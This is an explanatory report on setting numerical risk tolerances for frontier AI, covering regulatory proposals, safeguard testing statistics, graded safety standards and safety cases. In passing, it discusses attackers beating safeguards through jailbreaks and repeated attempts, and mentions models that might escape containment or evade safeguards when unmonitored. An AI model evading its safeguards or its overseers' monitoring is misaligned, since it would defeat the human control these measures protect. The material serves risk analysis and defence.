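In June 2026 Amodei argued that it was "time to go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation", likening AI to cars, aircraft and medicines (Quartz, 2026). In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers test for four dangers (biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research) and have an independent evaluator review their conclusions. It also wanted a way to "block or deter" the deployment of models that pose significant catastrophic risks.

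Under one of several options Anthropic offered, an agency could act when the developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" even with safeguards in place. One option for preventing overreach would bar the agency from relying on its own assessment of the risk, so it would be enforcing the judgement of the developer or the independent evaluator. The framework does not specify how likely a catastrophe must be for the risk to count as significant.

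A more detailed version leaked in October, in a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Both figures match California's. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

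The severity thresholds are low for a law about catastrophes, but the word "imminent" could exclude most of the danger. A cyberattack likely to kill 60 people next week would easily qualify. But suppose a model gives terrorists a 1% chance of killing a million people with a weapon that would take three years to build. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths, yet a judge could reasonably find that the danger was not imminent.

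Officials would also face a demanding procedure. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court in Washington (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would not defer to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require it to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

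Hashim prefers the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would set standards for evaluators, whereas Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects that self-certified auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft has better provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research, though.

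According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), Anthropic said its draft bill represented the proposals in its June framework. But the framework had suggested exploring licences for evaluators. It had also urged Congress not to override state laws without a federal regime at least as rigorous as the strongest measures it proposed. The draft would override state laws on frontier AI but leaves out some of those measures. After criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the section on state laws.

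### Government testing, certified failure rates and bans

Microsoft wants mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, against safety standards that governments set. It also wants limits on AI systems that carry out AI research on their own, and these limits would tighten as the systems became more autonomous and dangerous. Legislation would authorise further measures in advance, starting with extra information and testing and going as far as restrictions on computing power or "stronger public control". Microsoft is more tentative about prohibiting the most dangerous capabilities outright, and calls for an evidence-based conversation about whether to do so. It does not propose a probability of harm at which any of these measures would apply.

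In the first stage of Levy and Perl's scheme, a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of conditions under which the system must meet it. The authority must state δ publicly and choose it through a process that is defensible to the people affected. In the second stage, testers estimate the system's failure rate and certify the system only if the upper bound on their estimate is no higher than δ. Because δ is set before testing, the developer cannot change it after seeing the results.

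One example is a car's automatic braking system that has to recognise pedestrians. Testers make slightly altered copies of many images, adding glare, scratches on the lens or electronic noise. For each copy, they record the system's confidence in its highest-ranked wrong answer. If the scores for each image follow a bell curve, possibly after a mathematical transformation, the testers can calculate how often the system would choose a wrong answer. They average the results over all the images and add a margin for sampling error.

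With n images and 99% confidence, the standard formula for that margin, Hoeffding's inequality, gives

upper bound = average failure rate + √(ln 100 / 2n)

For the braking system, Levy and Perl use aviation's limit of one in a billion. Even if the average failure rate were zero, the margin alone would exceed this limit unless the testers used about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take some 73,000 years at a million images a second. More efficient statistical methods for rare failures would still need about 4.6 billion independent trials without a failure. A limit of 1 in 1,000 would be practical, since the formula would then require about 2.3 million images.

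The method also measures the wrong kind of failure for most of the catastrophes that worry AI developers. It measures mistakes under ordinary random variation, and Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks and conditions outside the certified range. When researchers applied it to language models with random typing errors, the scores often did not follow a bell curve, and without one the formal guarantee does not hold. The order of events is the part that would transfer to frontier AI, with a public body committing to a number before anyone tests the product.

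Other lawmakers would ban some systems altogether. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligent AI, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for developers who break the rules. Such a ban is a capability threshold set by the legislature, with no safeguards that would allow a company to proceed. It can be applied without estimating the probability of disaster, but it requires a definition of superintelligence and a way to recognise it before a company has finished building it. A permanent ban would also give up any benefits of superintelligence if researchers learned to make it safe. The ban in the AI Policy Institute's poll avoided this problem by lasting only until research proved the systems safe.

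| Law or proposal | Who sets the acceptable probability of harm |
|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The company |
| SB 53 | The company, which need not state one |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Nobody in advance; a court decides whether a risk is imminent |
| Microsoft's proposal | Governments, if their safety standards include one |
| Levy and Perl's certification | A public authority |
| Ban on superintelligence | Nobody; the legislature forbids the system whatever the probability |

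### Whether regulators know enough

Critics often object that governments understand AI less well than the companies do. The US government gave them an example on 12 June 2026, when it suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Institute for Law & AI wrote in a commentary that officials had apparently been caught by surprise and had improvised with export-control powers not meant for AI, without due process for the company.

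The institute concluded that Congress should pass a law. Governments will probably intervene in an emergency whether or not they have prepared. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which closed shortly before the June order, gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If officials agree on a limit beforehand, they are less likely to panic, and companies can plan for it.

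The objection also treats estimating a risk and deciding whether to accept it as one task. Estimating the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon takes technical knowledge, much of which the companies hold, but deciding whether a 1 in 10,000 chance is acceptable takes no special knowledge of neural networks. Governments may even be better at part of the estimate, since intelligence agencies know more than any developer about how many people are trying to build biological weapons.

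If a government set a strict limit on risk but accepted whatever risk estimate the company gave it, the company would effectively control both the limit and the estimate. This is a reason to pair a public limit with independent evaluation.

Governments have their own interests, too. A president might block the models of a company that had annoyed him, or waive the limit for one building weapons for the army. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote so many restrictions into its draft bill because the executive branch had already targeted the company. Courts can guard against such abuse. Under Anthropic's June framework, which is less drastic than the bill on this point, the agency could act at once in an emergency, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

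### Early numbers and national borders

A limit that Congress writes into law today may look misguided in three years. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could never set its own standard for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules. Some limits in older industries have lasted far longer than others. Britain's nuclear regulator dropped its industry-wide limit within four years, while American aviation still uses a figure from the Concorde era. To help keep the limit from becoming outdated, lawmakers could require one by statute but leave the number to an agency that must review it regularly. Anthropic's framework already proposes an annual review of which developers the rules cover.

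The argument from consent also applies to limits set by national governments. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, and the other 96% have no vote on what the US government tolerates. A national limit also corrects the financial incentive only partly. Suppose the $100 trillion loss fell on countries in proportion to the size of their economies. A US government that cared only about Americans would count about a quarter of the $100 billion expected yearly cost, or $25 billion. That is 25 times as much as the company counted, but it still leaves out most of the harm.

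AI development may also move from a country with a strict limit to one with a looser limit, much as users may leave a company that pauses for its competitors. Governments have more ways to respond than a company does. They can apply the same rule to every developer that sells in their market, including foreign ones, and they can negotiate with each other. Microsoft wants them to start by aligning their testing standards so that each can rely on the others' results. Agreeing on how to test a model would be easier than agreeing on how much risk to accept, on which regulators in older industries already differ widely.

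## How a tolerance sets the level of risk management

A developer's staff have to turn a risk tolerance into a plan of work, whoever sets it. They need to know how many tests to run, how strong the safeguards must be and who should check the results. They can't work this out from the tolerance alone, because the amount of work depends on how far the estimated risk exceeds it.

Suppose a developer's next model could help criminals carry out a cyberattack that does $100 billion in damage. The developer will accept at most a 0.1% chance of such an attack each year, and its experts estimate that the chance would be 2% without safeguards. That is twenty times the limit, so the safeguards must reduce the risk by at least 95%. If the experts had estimated the chance at 0.05%, the model would have met the limit without safeguards, and the developer would only have needed to check the estimate.

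The experts' estimate may be too low. If the true chance could be as high as 20%, and the developer wants to stay within its limit even then, the safeguards must remove 99.5% of the risk, letting through only a tenth of the share they could before.

### What a developer can do more of

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) describes five practices that developers currently use: filtering dangerous material out of the training data, adjusting the model's behaviour after the main training, monitoring how people use it, controlling who has access, and evaluating it before release. A developer can make any of these stricter, for example by monitoring every conversation instead of a sample.

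A developer can also bring in reviewers who depend on it less. In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot in which four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the pilot's terms, which include a secure workspace on site, a process for settling disputes and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

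A developer might scale its effort roughly as follows:

| | Risk far below the limit | Risk near or above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of testing | Automated question sets | Months of attempts by specialist attackers |
| Frequency of testing | Before each release | Throughout training and after release |
| Safeguards | Training the model to refuse | Also monitoring, data filtering and identity checks |
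| Staff and computing power | A few part-time reviewers | A permanent team, with computing power reserved for monitoring |
| Review | Colleagues from another team | Outsiders with access to internal systems |
| Approval | A product manager | The chief executive and the board |

In SaferAI's proposal, Campos and colleagues recommend that developers repeat their tests whenever the computing power used in training has grown by a set proportion. They also recommend testing at fixed intervals, because people keep finding tools and techniques that make a finished model more capable. The tolerance helps set the interval. If the residual risk is a quarter of the limit and doubles every four months, it will reach the limit in eight months, and an annual test would come too late.

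Campos and colleagues want a named senior manager to be responsible for each risk. That manager would make the approval decisions, and a chief risk officer would challenge them, because people who have to meet a deadline are poor judges of whether to delay. Internal auditors would report to a committee of the board.

The level of risk management also changes as a model moves from research to release. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) advise developers to update their risk assessment before each go/no-go decision on a major stage of development or a major investment. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company contains models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when its own staff use them, and adds protection against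 large-scale misuse when it releases them to the public. A model that only twenty researchers can access needs less protection against misuse by criminals than one with a billion users, but it may need more protection against theft.

NIST gives more general advice on this step in its Playbook, a set of suggestions that accompanies the AI Risk Management Framework. The relevant entry covers Govern 1.3, the outcome that ties the level of risk management to the organisation's tolerance, and is reproduced in myctrl.tools' *GOVERN-1.3*. NIST reasons that every organisation has finite resources and should direct them to the most important risks. Staff estimate the impact and likelihood of a harm, multiply or otherwise combine them into a score, and place the score on a scale. The scale can be as simple as red, amber and green, or be based on simulations. NIST suggests using the same scale for all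 of an organisation's AI systems and reassessing each system at key stages, depending partly on how often it changes.

This is a reasonable way to decide which system needs attention first, but it doesn't determine how much attention is enough. A model with a 2% chance of causing $100 billion in damage and one with a 20% chance would both be red on any sensible scale, yet to meet the same tolerance, the second needs safeguards that let through a tenth as large a share of the risk. The Playbook also puts reputational and financial losses on the same scale as harm to people, so a company could follow it and spend most of its effort protecting itself.

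### How SaferAI connects the limit to the safeguards

Campos and colleagues propose a more exact method that uses two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator is a sign of how dangerous a model is, such as its score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator is a sign of how well a safeguard works, such as the share of harmful requests it stops. The developer sets thresholds for the two in pairs, so that if a model reaches a risk threshold, its safeguards must reach the matching control threshold.

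In the cyberattack example, the developer starts with its tolerance of 0.1% a year. Staff then build a risk model that divides the attack into steps: choosing a target, finding a flaw, breaking in, spreading through the network and doing the damage. Experts estimate how likely each step is to succeed and how much an AI model would help the criminals.

Campos and colleagues suggest connecting these estimates to a test through a Delphi survey, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. The developer might ask them which hacking tasks a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by ten percentage points. The tasks the experts name become the benchmark. Unlike an ordinary benchmark score, a score on this one indicates whether the model would add that much risk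 in the real world, to the extent that the experts are right.

Suppose the experts judge that a model that completes 60% of the tasks would carry a 2% yearly risk without safeguards. The developer makes 60% its risk indicator threshold. In the simplest case, the minimum control indicator is then

C = 1 − T / R

where T is the tolerance, R is the yearly risk without safeguards for a model at the threshold, and C is the share of that risk the safeguards must remove. Here C is 1 − 0.1/2, or 95%. Only after this do engineers choose the safeguards. Campos and colleagues think it helps to settle how much protection the model needs before arguing about how to provide it.

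Any two of the three numbers determine the third. If the best available safeguards remove only 90% of the risk, a developer with a 0.1% limit can't let R go above 1%, so it must keep the model's hacking ability below the level that the experts associated with 2%. Campos and colleagues expect this to be the usual situation, because few safeguards work against the worst risks and developers can more easily vary what their models can do. A developer that releases the 2% model with 90% safeguards has accepted a risk of 0.2% a year, even if its policy sets a limit of 0.1%.

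Campos and colleagues give a fictional example that uses Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges. A model that scores 60% triggers a requirement for "security level 3", a grade of protection against theft of the model. That protection is supposed to keep the risk of $500 million in damage below 1% a year. The control indicator is a grade rather than a percentage because nobody can directly measure the share of thieves a company would stop. Campos and colleagues concede that linking capabilities to risks this way remains difficult with current methods.

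Campos and colleagues want control indicators for three kinds of protection. Containment is meant to prevent theft of the model and, for AI systems that act on their own, escape. Deployment measures limit what users can do, and a developer could track them by counting successful jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) each month. Assurance processes would provide evidence that a model capable of causing great harm will not do so of its own accord. One possible indicator is the share of the model's internal components that researchers can explain accurately. But in early 2025 they wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated an assurance process that gave strong guarantees for large language models. For a model that might escape human control, the formula therefore requires a number that developers did not know how to measure.

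A single control indicator can also hide how safeguards combine. Suppose a developer has two filters that each stop 80% of attacks. If they fail independently, only 4% of attacks get past both, which meets the 95% target. If every attack that gets past one also gets past the other, 20% get through and the residual risk is 0.4%, four times the limit. Staff therefore have to test the filters together.

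### How many tests are enough

The tolerance also determines how much testing the developer needs to support its claim. If safeguards must stop 95% of attacks, the largest acceptable failure rate is 5%. If the true failure rate were 5%, the chance that none of n independent attempts to get past the safeguards would succeed is 0.95ⁿ. For 59 attempts, that chance is just under 5%, so if none succeeds, the testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 5%. If the safeguards must stop 99.5% of attacks, the testers need 598 attempts without a success to reach the same confidence.

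A handy approximation for small failure rates is

n ≈ 3 × R / T

so a developer that halves its tolerance has to double its testing.

| | Risk without safeguards 2% | Risk without safeguards 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction needed | 20-fold | 200-fold |
| Share of the risk to remove | 95% | 99.5% |
| Attempts needed if none succeeds | 59 | 598 |
| Attempts needed if one succeeds | 93 | About 950 |
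| Failure rate that gives a 90% chance of no successes | 0.18% | 0.018% |

The last row matters for planning because a safeguard that stops exactly 95% of attacks meets the limit but would almost always fail this test, since at least one of the 59 attempts would probably succeed. To have a 90% chance of passing, the safeguard would have to stop about 99.8% of attacks. The developer can either build a safeguard much better than the limit requires or run many more tests and allow for a few failures.

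When engineers change the safeguard, testers also have to start again with new attempts that the engineers have not seen. Suppose one of 59 attempts succeeds and the engineers fix the weakness. If the testers repeat the same 59 attempts and all of them fail, the result shows little more than that the fix worked.

The choice of attempts matters because small changes in wording can change a model's answer. Levy and Perl cite research in which minor changes in syntax made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5–20% of the time. If a safeguard is allowed to fail 5% of the time in total, trivial rewording alone could account for all the permitted failures.

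### Attackers who learn

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent. That may be roughly true of ordinary users' mistakes, but it describes criminals poorly, because they change their approach after each failure and copy what worked for others.

An attacker can get past a safeguard through persistence alone. If a safeguard stops 95% of individual prompts and an attacker can try 50 times, the chance that at least one gets through is 92%, even if every try is independent. If the safeguard stops 99.5%, the chance is still 22%. So the developer has to count one attacker's whole campaign as a single attempt, with as much time and as many tries as a real attacker would have.

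Such tests are expensive. If each campaign takes two specialists four weeks, 59 campaigns take about nine person-years and 598 take about 92. Even then, specialists who have read the same research will try similar methods, and 59 teams using the same method provide little more evidence than one team. The developer would do better to recruit people with different skills and tell them how the safeguards work, because it is looking for the best attack, not the average one.

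After release, one successful attack can change the failure rate overnight. If someone finds a jailbreak that works on almost any request and posts it online, safeguards that stopped all 598 test attacks the month before will now stop hardly anyone who has seen the post. A pre-release test can't give a lasting failure rate, so the developer also needs monitoring and a way to fix weaknesses quickly. Monitoring can also reduce the number of tries. If the developer closes an account after three suspicious prompts and opening another is difficult, the attacker who faces 95% protection has a 14% chance of success instead of 92%.

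Stopping 95% of attackers may also remove far less than 95% of the risk. Suppose that 90 of every 100 attackers are novices who together account for a tenth of the risk, and the other ten are experts who account for the rest. Safeguards that stop every novice and half of the experts stop 95 of the 100 attackers but remove only 55% of the risk. In the example, that leaves a risk of 0.9% a year, nine times the limit, even though the developer has met its control indicator. The developer could avoid this by setting separate targets for novices and experts, or by measuring only against the most dangerous group.

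### Graded systems in other industries

Other industries often sort systems into a few grades of danger and require a set package of work for each. This is cruder than calculating a target for every system, but staff can apply it without arguing about probabilities each time.

The international standard IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems such as automatic shutdown equipment, has four safety integrity levels. For equipment that has to act only occasionally, each level corresponds to a range of risk reduction:

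| Safety integrity level | Factor by which the system must reduce risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The AI developer's twentyfold reduction would fall in level 1, and the two-hundredfold reduction in level 2. These are modest demands by the standards of industrial safety, but they may be harder to meet in AI. Engineers can look up how often a shutdown valve sticks, while an AI developer may have no such failure data for its safeguards and may face a model that tries to evade them.

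IEC 61508 uses failure rates mainly for hardware that wears out or breaks at random. For mistakes in design and software, it prescribes working methods that become more demanding at higher levels. Assessors must also be more independent at higher levels. Someone outside the project may be enough at level 1, but at level 4 the assessor must come from a separate organisation. AI safeguards mostly fail because of weaknesses in their design, so this part of the standard is the more relevant precedent.

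Aviation does the same for software. DO-178C, the main standard for software on airliners, has five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure would not affect safety. It sets 71 objectives for level A, 69 for B, 62 for C, 26 for D and none for E. At level C, tests must run every statement in the program. At level B, they must also make every decision in the code come out both true and false, and at level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the result on its own. Levy and Perl report that nobody has attributed a commercial airline crash to a failure of software certified under the standard.

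Despite that record, a graded system directs effort according to the grade, so when the grade is too low, every later step is likely to be too weak. Boeing rated unintended activation of a flight-control function on the 737 MAX as less than catastrophic, partly because it expected pilots to respond quickly. In two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the function's software pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading, as its designers had specified. The standard also checks software against written requirements, and nobody can write requirements that cover everything a general-purpose AI model might do.

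Biological laboratories grade their precautions without using probabilities. At biosafety level 1, staff work on an open bench with microbes that rarely harm healthy adults. Level 3 is for microbes that can cause serious or fatal disease if inhaled, and requires controlled airflow and two sets of self-closing doors. At level 4, for the most dangerous microbes, staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work through gloves in airtight cabinets. The grade depends on the microbe and what the staff intend to do with it.

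*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would create hazard levels for AI, modelled on biosafety levels and the US Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities. Government agencies would have six months to publish levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, along with the safeguards required at each level. Independent examiners would then check that developers had those safeguards.

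Such a scheme would be much easier to enforce than a limit of 0.1% a year. But biosafety officers can learn from decades of laboratory infections, and microbes change slowly. The next AI model may have abilities that no earlier one had. The agencies would still have to decide how much protection to require at each level, and they could use a tolerance to do so, as Koessler and colleagues propose for capability thresholds.

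### Deciding when to stop

Risk reduction can continue after the limit is met. In British law, employers must also reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable, which means taking every precaution whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to its benefit. This test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when part of an underground road collapsed. An employer who omits a precaution has to show that its cost would be grossly disproportionate.

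In the cyberattack example, a residual risk of 0.1% a year means an expected loss of $100 million a year. A safeguard that halved the risk would save the public $50 million. If it cost $60 million, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the developer would still have to adopt it because $60 million is not grossly more than $50 million. British nuclear inspectors have used factors of about 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. With those factors, the developer might have to spend from $100 million to $500 million. Halving the risk again would save only another $25 million, so each further step is harder to justify, and at some point the developer can stop.

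The test works less well when the possible harm has no clear upper bound. American agencies value a life at around $10 million. At that value for everyone on Earth, removing a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction would be worth $80 billion. If spending became grossly disproportionate only at 10 times the benefit, the threshold would be $800 billion. A company could spend all its money without reaching that threshold, so the test, applied literally, would give a developer little help in choosing which safeguards to adopt.

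A developer also needs to know when to stop testing, because more information is worth paying for only if it could change what the developer does. Suppose the developer thinks there is an 80% chance that the risk without safeguards is 2%, and a 20% chance that it is 20%. With its present 95% safeguards, the average residual risk is 0.28%, almost three times the limit. It can upgrade to 99.5% safeguards for $300 million a year, or first pay for a study that would settle which figure is right. The study has an 80% chance of showing that the upgrade is unnecessary, so it is worth up to $240 million a year to the developer. If the developer would upgrade whatever the study found, the study would be worth nothing for this decision. Because a finding of 2% would save the developer $300 million a year, someone else should choose who carries out the study.

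### Jones on how much society should spend

The calculations so far have covered one model. Jones (2025), who has also modelled how much extinction risk faster growth could justify, asks in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* how much a whole society should spend on safety. The paper starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's economic output in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk. Many experts think the danger from AI is at least that large.

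American agencies value a life at $10 million, which implies that avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average person, more than a year's economic output per person. How much of that amount society should spend depends on what the money would achieve.

In Jones's model, a person divides income y between consumption c and spending x on reducing the risk. Extinction, if it happens, comes once, at the end of a period of about ten years, with probability δ(x). The person chooses x to maximise

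u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is well-being from consumption during the period, V is the value of the rest of the person's life and β discounts it because it lies in the future. At the best level of spending, one more dollar of consumption is worth exactly as much as the extra safety it could buy. This gives

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × L

where s is the share of income spent on safety, η is the percentage fall in risk from a 1% rise in spending, and L is the value of remaining life in years of consumption. Jones first uses cautious round numbers. If η is 0.01, δ is 1% and L is 180, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so society should spend nearly 2% of its income.

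For the full model, he assumes that the risk would be 1% without any spending, that spending can remove at most half of it, and that a full year's output would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, or about $13,000 a year per American. Changing one assumption at a time gives a wide range:

| Assumption | Best spending, share of output a year | Risk that remains |
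|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Spending can remove up to 80% | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's output removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's output removes 80% of it | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Some value placed on future generations | 29.5% | 0.56% |

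Better safety methods can reduce how much society should spend on safety. If spending a year's economic output on safety would remove 80% of the removable risk instead of 50%, society gets more safety for less money, and the best share of output to spend falls.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including initial risks between 0% and 2%. The best share averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. Spending nothing was best when the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. If the initial risk were 0.1% and the other assumptions stayed as in the main case, the best share would be zero. Allowing initial risks of up to 10% raised the average share to 20.7%.

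Jones concludes that society is very likely spending too little, even if people care only about those alive today. This conclusion doesn't depend much on how much people value their lives, because a value of $5 million still gives 8.3%. The weakest part is the effectiveness of spending. Jones picked a range for it, and nobody has measured how much extinction risk a billion dollars of safety research removes.

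The model also assumes that society will develop AI, so it calculates the best amount to spend on safety but not whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In the main case, half of the initial 1% risk remains even with unlimited spending, so a society that wanted to keep the risk below 0.1% would have to change what it builds.

### Asking for a better argument as the stakes rise

Some of the evidence a developer needs can't be expressed as a number of tests. A safety case brings all the evidence together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

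A safety case starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support. In the cyberattack example, the main claim is that the chance of a $100 billion attack is at most 0.1% a year. It depends on the claims that the risk without safeguards is at most 2%, that the safeguards remove 95% of it, and that both will remain true while people use the model. The 59 attempts support only the claim about safeguards. If the three claims are independent and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all three are true is 86%. A reviewer who wants to be 95% sure of the main claim needs stronger evidence for each of the three claims.

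Developers can match their safety argument to the danger a model poses. For a weak model, test results showing that it can't complete hacking tasks may be enough. For a model that can complete them, the developer must show that its safeguards work against determined attackers. For a model that might evade the safeguards itself, the developer needs evidence of how it behaves when it isn't being monitored, and Campos and colleagues found no adequate method for getting that evidence.

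OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and says it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Safety cases in older industries usually cover a finished plant or aircraft, but OpenAI wants to apply them to training because a model could cause harm before anyone decides to release it.

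Under the guidelines, someone outside the group that wrote the safety case also looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report with a separate view of the risk, as 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article. The training team has to answer the report. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the safety case, and any one of them can veto the run. OpenAI must pause the affected runs if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the safety case. These checks are stronger than a single executive's signature, but everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and the guidelines don't state how much risk would justify a veto.

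In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues against relying on safety cases to decide when development should halt, because nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Reviewers will therefore have to use unprincipled judgement while under great pressure to approve. Westover expects companies to "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

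In principle, a lack of good evidence should lead to more refusals, because the developer has to prove its case. Westover predicts that in practice it won't. Whether this prediction is right probably depends on the reviewers. An outside body that loses nothing by refusing could still refuse when the evidence is weak, while colleagues who have spent a year on the model may be more willing to excuse gaps in the argument. A numerical tolerance would make this somewhat harder, since they would have to explain why the evidence supports 0.1%, not merely why the model seems safe.

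### When no available effort is enough

When even the best safeguards leave the risk above the limit, Campos and colleagues would put development on hold until better ones exist. Barrett and colleagues quote NIST's instruction that development and deployment should cease "in a safe manner" when the risk is unacceptable. Stopping safely matters because the model still exists after a release is cancelled, so thieves could steal it and staff could use it internally.

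The developer may be able to reduce the danger without halting completely. If its safeguards remove 90% of the risk and the limit is 0.1%, it needs to lower the risk before safeguards from 2% to 1%. It might do this by offering the model's hacking abilities only to security firms it has vetted, or by removing some of those abilities. If the risk before safeguards is actually 20%, it needs a twentyfold reduction, and small restrictions on access are unlikely to be enough.

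Westover also objects to halting only at this point, which he compares to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may work less well than expected. Even a company that never releases a dangerous model may have its methods stolen, and other companies and governments may have too little time to agree on a joint pause. As a stopgap, he would restrict the use of recent models in AI research now, without waiting for proof that a particular model is dangerous. He acknowledges that pausing for too long could delay AI's benefits or let an adversary build powerful AI first.

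Planning ahead would partly answer this objection. Campos and colleagues want developers to do most of their risk management before the final training run. Scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it, can help staff predict which risk indicator thresholds the model will cross. If staff expect the model to need safeguards that remove 99.5% of the risk, and engineers can remove only 90%, the developer can decide not to start the run. At that point it has spent less money and has no dangerous model to guard.

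## Whether AI risk can be estimated well enough to compare with a limit

A developer that underestimates its risk can exceed a numerical limit while appearing to meet it, so whether the limit protects anyone depends on the estimate. AI risk is hard to estimate for three reasons. Nobody has good statistics on how often AI models contribute to disasters. The worst disasters could be of almost any size, up to human extinction. And a model might cause harm in a way that nobody has thought of, which the estimate would leave out.

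These problems need different treatment. Asking more experts may improve an estimate of how many terrorists will try to make a virus, but it won't help if all the experts have overlooked the same kind of attack.

### Estimating losses from cyberattacks

SaferAI has made one of the most detailed attempts to put numbers on AI risk. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each, they first estimated the yearly loss without AI by multiplying four quantities:

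yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They then estimated how each quantity would change if the attackers had an AI model that could complete particular tasks in Cybench or BountyBench, two sets of hacking tests.

In one of the nine scenarios, a moderately skilled criminal group attacks small companies with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. SaferAI asked 43 cybersecurity experts to help, and nine agreed. For each quantity, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in between. They then discussed their answers in an online workshop and estimated everything again. Each expert made 50 estimates for this one scenario. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used five simulated experts, all copies of the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing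 different specialists.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI models of late 2025 raised the expected loss. But when SaferAI had both human and simulated experts assess the ransomware scenario, the humans predicted a much larger increase, in some cases more than ten times as large. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These quantities are multiplied together, so if the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage were each 70% too low, the estimated yearly loss would be too low by a factor of 37.

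In the other two scenarios, AI appeared to reduce the risk. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts, who expected AI tools to hinder the attackers and often gave much narrower ranges than those in the original estimates without AI. A developer that took the figures literally could report that its model makes state espionage less harmful. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now, though they think the results can help with comparisons, such as ranking which attacks to defend against first.

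The human experts also made mistakes. One gave a figure for AI-assisted attacks that was only a third of the level without AI, apparently because they had ignored the starting value. The starting values are uncertain too, because criminals rarely publicise their failures and companies do not always report attacks.

The calculation also assumes that attackers have full access to the AI model's dangerous abilities and that defenders do not improve. It therefore estimates the risk before safeguards, whereas a tolerance usually applies to the residual risk, which remains with safeguards in place. SaferAI could multiply the result by the chance that attackers get past the safeguards, but someone would have to estimate that chance too.

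### Forecasts of biological attacks

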